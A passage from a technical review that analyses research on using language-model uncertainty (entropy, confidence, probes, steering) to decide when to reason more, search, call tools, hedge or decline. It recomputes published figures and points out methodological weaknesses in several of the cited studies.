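The learned rule did best on open-ended maths with Qwen3 models, where it saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the fixed limit but was 2.4 to 2.9 points less accurate than full reasoning. Which method was better also depended on the permitted share of lost questions. As that share rose from 5% to 20%, the ranking changed at least once in eight of the 15 combinations.

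These results make many published savings hard to interpret, because the savings are measured against full reasoning. *EAT*, however, reports that its rule used tokens more efficiently than a fixed budget. *LYNX* (2025) reports that its learned rule matched or beat DEER and another adaptive method in nearly every setting, but comparing adaptive methods with each other doesn't show whether any of them would beat a fixed limit on the same task.

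Neither kind of rule carries over safely to a new task. When Dong and colleagues chose a setting on one benchmark and used it on another, it lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairs. Choosing the setting again on the new benchmark kept the loss within the limit in every pair. This requires labelled questions, which a developer can also use to check whether a fixed limit is enough.

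If the server can keep the reasoning in memory, a trial answer requires only a few extra tokens. Otherwise the system has to send the whole chain to the model again for each trial answer, which can cancel out the advantage of frequent checks.

### When to think more

A system can do extra work when the model is unsure, instead of stopping early when it is sure. Extra work often helps wherever it is done, so an improvement over a single attempt doesn't show that the uncertainty signal helped. The signal helps only if extra work at the points it identifies improves results more than the same amount of work at random points.

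Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MUR*, compare each step of a solution with the steps before it. The uncertainty of step t, written mₜ, is the average negative log-probability of its tokens. A running average, which they call momentum uncertainty, keeps track of the chain so far:

Mₜ = αMₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)mₜ, with M₀ = 0

The system does extra work on a step if exp(mₜ) > exp(Mₜ₋₁)/γ. With the default value of 0.9 for both α and γ, this is the same as mₜ > Mₜ₋₁ + 0.105. If the running average is 0.20, a step at 0.25 goes through unchanged, but a step at 0.40 triggers extra work and raises the average to 0.22.

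The running average starts at zero and moves only a tenth of the way towards each new value, so it stays low for a long time. In a chain where every step had an uncertainty of 0.3, the rule would trigger at each of the first ten steps, even though none was more uncertain than the others. The solutions in these experiments averaged only four to seven steps, so the rule behaves much like a preset threshold that rises slowly.

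The extra work can take several forms. In guided search, the model writes several versions of the step and the system keeps the best one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with guided search, averaged over three sets of maths problems and one of graduate-level science questions:

| Steps that get extra work | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.56% | 2,703 |
| All | 46.79% | 12,428 |
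| Those chosen by MUR | 48.17% | 5,318 |

The savings were smaller for other kinds of extra work. When a second model criticised only the uncertain steps, Qwen3-8B wrote about as many tokens as when the critic reviewed every step, and Qwen3-1.7B wrote 26% more, although the critic did less work. When the extra work was Qwen3's own reasoning mode, the two smaller models saved about 10% of their tokens and Qwen3-8B used slightly more.

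Yan and colleagues also gave extra work to the same number of steps chosen at random, and accuracy was on average 1.72 points lower than with MUR. Random selection was slightly worse than doing extra work on every step. This is direct evidence that the signal helped to find the right steps, although its advantage over random selection is small and two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

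Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, apply the idea to programming. Their method, UnCert-CoT, checks the model's uncertainty at the start of each new line of code, where the model has to decide what the program does next. It uses one of two measures:

U = H / log V, or U = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

H is the token entropy, V is the vocabulary size, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If U is above a threshold, the model writes five short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a version of the line, and the system keeps the version with the largest average gap between p₁ and p₂. Otherwise the model writes the line directly.

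The two measures can differ widely. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the second measure is 1, its maximum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first is only 0.69/10.4 = 0.07. This tie would not reach an entropy threshold of 0.2, which requires a spread as wide as about eight equally likely tokens.

With the second measure, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 56.1% of HumanEval's 164 Python tasks, up from 48.1%, a gain of 13 tasks. The best rival method, which plans the whole program first, reached 54.2%. On the harder MHPP benchmark, which has 210 problems, the entropy measure reached 26.2%. Zhu and colleagues report gains over the best baselines of 3.5% and 6.1%, but these are relative figures, equal to about three problems on each benchmark. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved by one problem on HumanEval.

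Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold but did not test triggering the reasoning at random lines. With thresholds below 0.1, the model reasoned before most lines and did worse than with no reasoning at all. Reasoning less often clearly helped, but reasoning equally rarely at random lines might have avoided much of the same harm. Part of the gain also comes from the five attempts. With only one piece of reasoning per uncertain line, the entropy version solved 22.9% of MHPP, no better than the unassisted model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues note in their survey that such methods are sensitive to the threshold.

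### A second attempt when entropy is high

The system can also apply the test to whole questions. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 answer 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and calculated the entropy over the ten answer options. If the entropy was above a threshold or the top option's probability was too low, Sun gave the model its first answer, a note that it had been uncertain, and an instruction to start afresh. The second answer replaced the first.

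| Questions asked again | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.72% |
| The 61.06% with high uncertainty | 84.03% |
| All | 84.35% |

Sun did not test asking a random 61.06% of the questions again, but the expected result follows from these figures. Asking every question again gains 23.63 points, so a random 61.06% would gain 0.6106 × 23.63 = 14.4 points, for an accuracy of about 75.1%. The uncertainty rule scored about nine points higher. It avoided 39% of the second attempts with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't make the second attempts more accurate, since asking every question again scored higher still.

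The gain from the second attempt probably reflects a poor first attempt more than the use of uncertainty. On the first attempt, the model got 14.4% of the history questions and 16.3% of the law questions right, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a much older model, scores 70.1% on the history questions. The rule triggered a second attempt on at least 98% of the questions in each subject, after which accuracy rose to 74.5% in history and 66.3% in law. In this experiment, the rule mostly selected between subjects rather than between individual questions.

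The published figures also raise doubts about the signal. Sun tried 16 pairs of thresholds, but they produced only three different shares of repeated questions: 52.80%, 61.06% and 76.31%. Real probabilities vary smoothly, so changing a threshold should usually change the share at least slightly. All 16 results are consistent with the measured probability always being divided equally among some number of options. The entropy would then be 0.69 for two options, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, so moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would not change the share.

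A second coincidence supports this reading. Among right answers, the average entropy and the average negative log-probability of the right option are both 0.844456. The two are equal when the probability is divided equally, but otherwise they would hardly ever match to six decimal places. The rule may therefore have depended on how many options received any measured probability, not on how strongly the model preferred one.

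Other models gained much less. Qwen3-235B rose from 81.4% to 82.6% after a second attempt at 65% of the questions, and Qwen3-30B rose from 76.4% to 77.3% after a second attempt at 58%. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning version gained 2.7 points from repeating only 21%. On the original MMLU, where DeepSeek-V3.2 already got 91.13% right, the method added 0.05 points, or seven more correct answers out of 14,042. Sun did not repeat all the questions with these models or on this benchmark, so the gain from repeating randomly chosen questions cannot be calculated.

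### Choosing the most certain continuation

MUR and UnCert-CoT consider alternatives only when a step looks uncertain. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, do so at every step:

1. Sample k possible next steps, where k is 2, 4 or 8. A step ends at a double line break and has between 5 and 300 tokens.
2. Calculate the average self-certainty of each candidate's tokens.
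3. Add the candidate with the highest average to the solution and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the model gives a final answer or the solution has 40 steps.

Unlike majority voting, the method needs no final answers to count, so it can also work on open-ended tasks.

They tested five small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on MATH-500 and on 100 problems based on GSM8K. The method generally matched or beat a single greedy run, even with only two candidates per step. It also matched or beat majority voting that used a similar number of tokens in several cases, but not all. It helped with Danish translations of the GSM8K problems too, where it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to as much as four times that of a single run.

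Two limitations of the experiment weaken this evidence for self-certainty. Legrand and colleagues did not compare their method with choosing one of the k candidates at random, which would show how much the score contributes. The single run was also limited to 1,500 tokens, while 40 steps of up to 300 tokens allow a solution of 12,000, so some of the gain may come from solutions that would otherwise have been cut off.

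Their most useful result is that choosing among candidates helped most when limited to the first one to five steps. On 100 MATH-500 problems, they let Qwen2.5-3B choose among 16 candidates per step for only the first few steps and then finish normally. Accuracy was lower when it chose at every step. Right and wrong solutions already differed in self-certainty at the earliest steps, which suggests that the model's initial plan largely determines whether it succeeds.

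Legrand and colleagues attribute the later decline to over-optimisation. Each choice favours text that is easy to predict, and after many choices this preference can influence the result more than the content does. Kang and colleagues saw something similar with complete answers as the number of samples grew.

### High-entropy tokens as choice points

Uncertainty is also spread unevenly across tokens, which is another reason not to minimise it everywhere. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

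The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Those with the highest included "wait", "however", "suppose", "assume" and "thus". Such words often determine the next step in the argument. After "suppose" the model introduces an assumption, and after "wait" it usually goes back to check something. Some choices, such as "since" or "because", are only stylistic, so high entropy doesn't always mean that the reasoning could go in different directions.

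To test whether the forks matter, they changed the temperature separately for the tokens above and below 0.672. A lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If a model gives "wait" a probability of 0.4 and "thus" 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales both, which gives 0.16/0.52 = 0.31 for "wait" and 0.69 for "thus". Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model would never write "wait" at this point, even if checking the previous step would have revealed a mistake.

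Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 much more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising the temperature at high-entropy tokens left accuracy much higher than raising it at the others, which could turn the text into nonsense. A model choosing between two approaches may need some randomness to find the better one, but randomness in the middle of a word or an equation has no benefit.

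High entropy within a chain is therefore not a reliable sign of error. It may mean that the model lacks a fact, that several approaches are reasonable, or that the model is about to check its work. MUR responds to uncertainty by examining the step more closely, which preserves the alternatives. Always taking the most certain continuation discards them, which may partly explain why this rule helped Legrand and colleagues' models only in the first few steps. Steering a model away from expressing doubt, or rewarding low entropy in training, could also suppress useful alternatives.

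### Min-p sampling

Min-p sampling tries to allow randomness only where the model is uncertain. At each position it removes unlikely tokens before drawing one at random, and the cut-off depends on the probability of the most likely token. As Li and colleagues define it, a token v stays in the draw if

p(v) ≥ p_min × (the highest probability of any token)

In the earlier question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.05. With p_min = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which excludes "Melbourne". Rescaling the other two gives "Canberra" 0.67 and "Sydney" 0.33. If the most likely token had a probability of only 0.15, as it might at the start of a story, the cut-off would be 0.015 and a token with a probability of 0.05 would remain.

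The usual alternative is top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. In the example, top-p would keep "Canberra" and "Sydney", as min-p does. Neither method protects against a plausible wrong answer. Min-p raises the chance of "Sydney" from 30% to 33% because it removes the less likely options.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p and reported advantages on graduate-level science questions and in creative writing, particularly at high temperatures. In a creative-writing test judged by a language model, min-p had a win rate of 52.01%, compared with 50.07% for top-p. Human readers also rated sets of three texts from 1 to 10, and the paper reported higher scores for min-p in both quality and diversity.

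*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) re-examined this evidence and found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as ordinary sampling. More tuning gives a method more chances to score well by luck. In the data released later, min-p often failed to beat the other two methods once statistical uncertainty was taken into account.

They also found that the paper had selected scores unevenly. Each method had two scores in the creative-writing test:

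| Method | Reported score | Other score |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p | 52.01% | 50.14% |
| Top-p | 50.07% | 50.43% |

The paper reported the higher score for min-p and the lower score for top-p, a difference of 1.94 points. The difference is 1.58 points using the higher score for both, and 0.07 points using the lower score for both.

Some of the difference in diversity in the human ratings may come from the settings and not from the method. For the low-diversity comparison, the original study set top-p to 0.1 and min-p to 0.2. A top-p of 0.1 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so the three texts would have been nearly identical much of the time. A min-p of 0.2 keeps every token that is at least a fifth as likely as the top one, which leaves much more room for variety.

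More recent results on reasoning show little difference between these methods. When Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B vote over eight answers to each GSM8K problem, accuracy was 39.0% with min-p, 38.7% with top-p combined with a limit on the number of candidate tokens, and 40.9% with a fixed probability cut-off. On MMLU-Pro, all three scored between 17.2% and 17.4%. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 did slightly better than all three on both benchmarks.

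## Deciding when to look something up, hedge or decline

Extra samples and longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. When an uncertainty signal suggests an answer is probably wrong, a system can search for the missing information, have the model express doubt, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm an error would do.

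### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

This is above zero, and therefore better than declining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer (c = 1), the system should answer when p, its probability of being right, is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. On a test that doesn't penalise errors, c is 0 and a guess can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues found this problem in nine of ten benchmarks.

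The rule needs a calibrated probability. With c = 9, a system that uses a stated confidence of 95% as its probability will answer. If only 80% of such answers are right, the system loses one point per answer on average (10 × 0.8 − 9 = −1).

Searching is a third option. If a search costs k points and changes the probability of a right answer from p to q, it is better than answering directly when

(1 + c)(q − p) > k

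Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c = 3 points, and declining earns 0. The system has a p = 0.6 chance of being right if it answers directly and a q = 0.8 chance if it searches first, but searching deducts k = 0.1 points. Answering directly earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, and searching earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so searching is narrowly the best choice. If q were only 0.7, searching would earn −0.3 and the system should decline.

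An uncertainty signal estimates how likely a model is to answer correctly without searching, but the decision to search also depends on how likely it is to answer correctly after searching. A model may be unsure about something that searching can't resolve, and misleading search results can make it less likely to answer correctly than if it hadn't searched.

### Searching when token probability drops

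FLARE (Jiang et al., 2023) searches while the model is writing. When a token's probability falls below a threshold, the system retrieves documents, has the model rewrite the passage using them, and continues to the next uncertain token. In a sentence about a minor politician, for example, a model might give the words "was born in" a probability near 100% but the year only 20%, and so trigger a search. Harmless uncertainty about wording can also trigger a search, so DRAGIN, a 2024 successor, ignores very common words.

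*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such purpose-built methods with 27 general uncertainty measures, including average token entropy and the similarity of repeated answers. All of them used Llama-3.1-8B and the same search over Wikipedia. With the general measures, the model first answers without documents, then a small classifier decides from the uncertainty score whether to search and answer again. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 questions from each dataset, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. Questions in the last three datasets require facts from more than one document.

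| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty measure | Best purpose-built method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% (0.81) | 49.6% (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% (0.96) | 29.8% (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% (0.28) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% (0.98) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.8% (3.45) |
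| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% (0.99) | 14.0% (3.63) |

The uncertainty trigger clearly helped on TriviaQA, where the model already knew many of the answers and searching for every question lowered its accuracy. With the trigger, the model searched for only 28% of the questions and scored 5.2 points higher than when it searched for all of them. Searching for a random 28% would give about 62.9% accuracy, so choosing the right questions accounted for about 3.3 of those points.

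On the other five datasets, the trigger beat constant searching by two to eight questions out of 500. Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best of 27 measures separately for each dataset, which could produce gains of that size by luck. On four of the five, the trigger also searched for at least 96% of the questions, so it differed little from constant searching.

The purpose-built methods did better on questions that need several documents, probably because they search repeatedly rather than because of their uncertainty signals. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN scored 45.6%. IRCoT, which uses no uncertainty signal and searches again after each reasoning step until it has an answer, scored 45.4%. DRAGIN's signal had an AUROC of only 0.46 for predicting whether the model could answer unaided, compared with 0.68 for average token entropy. A method can therefore improve results even when its signal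 is no better than chance at this prediction. FLARE did worse than searching once for every question on four of the six datasets.

These triggers worked fairly well on new datasets. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4% in relative terms, although the system tended to search more often.

### Agents that choose their own tools

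Newer models can decide for themselves when to call a search engine or a calculator. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models on 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities from real chat logs. A language model judged the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the seven models made almost no real choice, since they searched for 0%, 92%, 95% and 100% of the entities. These are the results for the other three:

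| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Same share at random | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The random column is calculated from the scores for never and always searching. The two open-weight models did clearly better than chance at choosing when to search, so their choices seem to partly reflect what information they lack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did no better than chance, although searching also helped it little on average.

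The hindsight column takes the better of two outcomes for each entity, so part of its advantage is luck. Still, searching can do harm. With GPT-OSS-120B, it improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that had fallen short without it but made 32% of the 150 good ones worse, though some of those would probably have scored lower on any second attempt.

Wu and colleagues distinguish *need*, meaning the model would do badly alone (a low p), from *utility*, the improvement the tool brings (q − p). They trained small networks to predict each from the model's activations. The network for need was generally more accurate than the model's own report. When the number of tool calls was limited, using this network to allocate them improved average results for all six open-weight models. The networks for utility were not reliable, since predicting utility also requires knowing what the tool will return.

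Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied the opposite problem, in which models call tools too often. Six Qwen3 and Llama models made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 tasks, a third of which were easy enough for most models to solve alone. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For each call per task that Qwen3-4B cut, its accuracy fell by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones. Asking a model to reason about whether it needed a tool could lower accuracy even more. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it would use a tool but never produced a valid call.

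Sun and colleagues found that a probe worked better than prompting for deciding when to use a tool. They had each model try 900 training tasks without tools and trained the probe to predict failure from the activations at the end of the prompt. Its AUROC on new tasks was between 0.89 and 0.96. Depending on the probe's prediction, the system started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" or one saying that the model could solve it directly, and the model then continued the reply. This reduced tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, while the best prompting method with similar accuracy reduced them by only 4.2%.

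The probe may partly detect the type of task, because the training and test tasks came from the same 15 environments, and the hard ones included trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented entities. That would still help decide when to call a tool, but the main benefit is lower cost, since accuracy fell slightly.

A confidence score that works for the final answer may not work for tool calls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a finding that an agent's confidence that it needs a tool and its confidence in its final answer can be miscalibrated in different directions. One correction can't fix both, so a developer may need a separate threshold for each decision.

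### Letting a model decline

The most detailed evidence on declining comes from a four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. In Phase 1, models had to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 factual questions, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer and calibrated it by *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant using 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which greatly lowered the model's very high probabilities.

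This confidence may predict correctness less well than the study's main text suggests. The main text reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, which appears to come from the calibration questions, and 0.81 for Gemma 3 27B. For the 1,000 questions in the experiment, a supplementary table lists 0.746 for GPT-4o and 0.631 for Gemma. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps between samples from one dataset, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

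Phase 2 added a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that "It's better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on c. Out of 100 questions, GPT-4o gave up 33.7 right answers to avoid 22.9 wrong ones, so the option pays only if

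c > 33.7 / 22.9 ≈ 1.5

An error therefore has to cost more than about 1.5 right answers. If it costs more than 30.0 / 13.4 ≈ 2.2, GPT-4o's remaining answers also lose points on average, and declining every question would be better. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other two models with consistent figures:

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Right / wrong / declined with the option | Values of c for which the option is best |
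|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% / 13.4% / 56.6% | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 40.1% / 16.1% / 43.8% | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 13.8% / 4.2% / 82.0% | 1.9 to 3.3 |

The ranges are narrow because the models weren't very selective about which questions they declined. If GPT-4o had declined 56.6% of the questions at random, it would have gotten about 27.6% of all questions right and 15.8% wrong. By choosing which ones to decline, it got only 2.4 more right and 2.4 fewer wrong per 100 questions, so most of the drop in errors came from answering fewer questions.

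Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o declined half the time when its Phase 1 confidence was about 77%. By the threshold formula, this threshold is right if an error does as much harm as 0.77 / 0.23 ≈ 3.3 right answers do good. The estimate depends on the statistical model. The coefficients of their simplest fit put the halfway point at 56%, which gives 1.3 right answers instead of 3.3. GPT-4o also declined less often only gradually as its confidence rose. With a halfway point of 77%, it would still decline about a quarter of the questions on which its confidence was 97%.

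The models' stated confidence also helped predict whether they would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities. But it predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across four models. In Gemma 3, a probe trained to predict correctness from activations reached only 0.59, and it did not improve predictions of declining beyond what stated confidence and answer probabilities already provided.

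### Steering the decision to decline

The Phase 3 steering experiment reduced the share of questions that Gemma 3 27B declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. To find out how the steering worked, Kumaran and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

They considered two routes. Steering could move probability from the declining option to the real answers (M₁), or make the model more willing to answer at the same level of confidence (M₂). M₁ is the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of declining. For M₂, they fitted curves relating confidence to declining with and without steering, and took the difference between the curves at each question's confidence. With X as the strength and direction of the steering, they estimated

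M₁ = a₁X and M₂ = a₂X

log-odds of declining = dX + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The effect through M₁ (a₁b₁) was −0.55, the effect through M₂ (a₂b₂) was −0.22, and the effect that neither explains (d) was −0.32. The total effect, estimated without M₁ and M₂, was −0.82. The study therefore attributes 67.1% of the effect to shifted confidence and 26.2% to a changed policy.

These percentages are not shares of a whole, because effects on log-odds don't add up exactly when a regression includes more variables. The three effects sum to −1.09, a third more than the total. The unexplained part is 39% of the total, although the two published percentages seem to leave only about 7%.

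The analysis assumes that steering changes confidence, which then changes the decision to decline, and that no unmeasured factor affects both. The researchers compared each question with itself, which removes fixed differences between questions, and the result held when they controlled for difficulty. But steering could have changed something else that affected both confidence and the decision.

A bigger problem is that M₁ is almost a measure of the decision. Gemma always picked its most likely option, so it declined exactly when the probability of declining was higher than that of the best real answer. M₁ measures the change in the difference between those two probabilities. A large effect through M₁ is therefore nearly guaranteed, whether the steering changed the model's confidence in its knowledge or just its preference for the fifth option. The experiment shows that activations along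 this direction affect declining, but the 67.1% adds little evidence that they represent confidence.

The small change in accuracy on the answered questions, from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, supports the same conclusion. Out of 100 questions, the low-confidence setting gave about 19.8 right and 13.7 wrong answers, and the high-confidence setting gave 49.9 right and 43.1 wrong. Making the model more cautious removed 30.1 right answers along with 29.4 wrong ones, so the questions it stopped answering were only slightly harder for it than the ones it still answered.

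### Telling a model which threshold to use

In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. If a model followed this instruction exactly, a developer could set the threshold in the prompt to c / (1 + c).

GPT-4o followed it only loosely. For a question with a calibrated confidence of C%, it declined half the time when the instructed threshold was about

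T = 1.80C − 97.6

At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o declines half the questions when the threshold is 46%, although a model that followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o would decline about 18% of such questions even with a threshold of 0%. DeepSeek-V3 followed the instruction much more closely, declining half the questions at a threshold of about 76% for the same confidence.

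Raising the threshold by 10 points increased GPT-4o's accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 points. The prompt's wording also affected how often a model declined. Gemma 3 hardly ever declined with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%.

When token probabilities are available, it is safer to calibrate them and apply the threshold in the program that runs the model. This makes the cut-off exact, but it doesn't make a weak signal more selective. These results come from models that answered with a single number and no reasoning, so a reasoning model may behave differently.

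### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

An unsure model can also give its best guess and say that it might be wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls how much doubt the wording of an answer expresses, which the paper calls *verbal uncertainty*.

To find the direction, they sampled answers to many factual questions and had Llama-3.1-70B rate how much doubt each answer expressed. They took the questions with the most and least hesitant answers, averaged each group's activations at the last token of the question, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this direction during generation made the answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on two other sets of questions.

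The system has to decide how much doubt to add to each answer. Ji and colleagues measure semantic entropy, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and compare it with verbal uncertainty. When a detector based on the two measures flags a likely error, the strength of the steering is

α = semantic entropy − verbal uncertainty

with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum. If a model's sampled answers disagree a good deal (0.8) but sound confident (0.1), α is 0.7, or the maximum if that is lower. If the answers agree fairly well (0.3) and already sound hesitant (0.5), α is 0 and nothing changes. The method can add doubt but never removes it.

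These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over three sets of questions:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | about 0% | 3.4% |
| Refusal | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points, but wrong answers overall fell by only 6.7 points, to 25.7%, because the model still makes the remaining 3.4 points of false statements with a hedge. Most of the benefit came from refusals, even though the aim was to express doubt with more nuance. Ji and colleagues attribute the lost correct answers to noise in semantic entropy, which can be high even when the answers to a question are correct, because they include different extra details.

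The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. Confident wrong answers fell from 29.7% to 23.5% and correct ones from 64.1% to 62.9%, while refusals rose from 6.1% to 10.1%.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on the direction. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, confident wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to 26.2% with the real direction and to 35.2% with random vectors of the same strength, so random vectors produced more than a third of the reduction. On TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the real direction and to 20.1% with random vectors, which produced about three-quarters of the reduction. The random vectors acted only when the detector had flagged an error, so this control tests the direction but not the choice of questions.

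Estimating both kinds of uncertainty with probes takes less compute than sampling answers, but the results were somewhat worse. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, confident wrong answers fell from 33.7% to 29.7% with probes and to 21.6% with sampling.

### Correcting stated confidence

The same approach can change the percentage a model states as its confidence, instead of its wording. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so the accuracy information in the activations had little connection with the model's stated confidence.

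To control a model's stated confidence, researchers built a steering vector from its activations. They asked how confident the model was in its answer to the same question under 11 prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident. The vector is the average of the activations when the stated confidence was above 75% minus the average when it was below 25%. Comparing responses to the same question keeps the question's topic and difficulty out of the vector.

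For each question, the system uses the accuracy probe's predicted chance of success as the target confidence, then looks up the steering strength that produces this confidence on average. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45.3% without steering and 37.4% at a strength of −0.25. If the probe predicts a 37% chance of success, the system therefore steers at about −0.25.

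| Model | Calibration error on MATH before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The errors are in percentage points. The model states its confidence in a separate run, so steering doesn't change its answers. Miao and Ungar chose this design because steering a model while it solved a problem lowered its accuracy.

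The improvement depends on the probe, since steering only makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. A system could instead show that estimate directly to the user, but the published comparison doesn't include this simpler option. The estimate also applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular attempt succeeded.

### Fewer false statements or more right answers

The table shows how each method changed the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, and how harmful an error has to be for the change to be worthwhile. For TriviaQA, any response without the reference answer counts as wrong.

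| Change | Right answers | Wrong answers | Pays if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching on uncertainty instead of always (Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA) | +5.2 | −5.2 | 0 or less |
| Letting GPT-4o decline | −33.7 | −22.9 | 1.5 |
| Adding doubt to Llama-3.1-8B's answers | −2.1 | −6.7 | 0.3 |
| Correcting stated confidence | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

Of searching, hedging and declining, only searching produced more right answers, because only searching gives the model new information. The uncertainty signal helped by preventing searches that would have made answers worse, but this gain was clear on only one of six datasets. For tool-using agents, the signal mostly reduced the number of tool calls.

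The other gains are fewer or better-labelled false statements. Adding doubt removed about three wrong answers for each right one lost, which made it far more selective than GPT-4o's own decisions to decline. But the two experiments used different models and questions, and GPT-4o chose from four options, where even a guess is right a quarter of the time. A corrected confidence score reduces errors only if the reader or another program acts on it.

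A system can combine these actions by searching first and then applying the answering threshold to the new answer. Its estimate of q would then need to account for unreliable search results. Zhang and colleagues note that most existing methods address whether to call a tool but not what to do when its output is uncertain or wrong.

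## Changing activations to make wrong answers right

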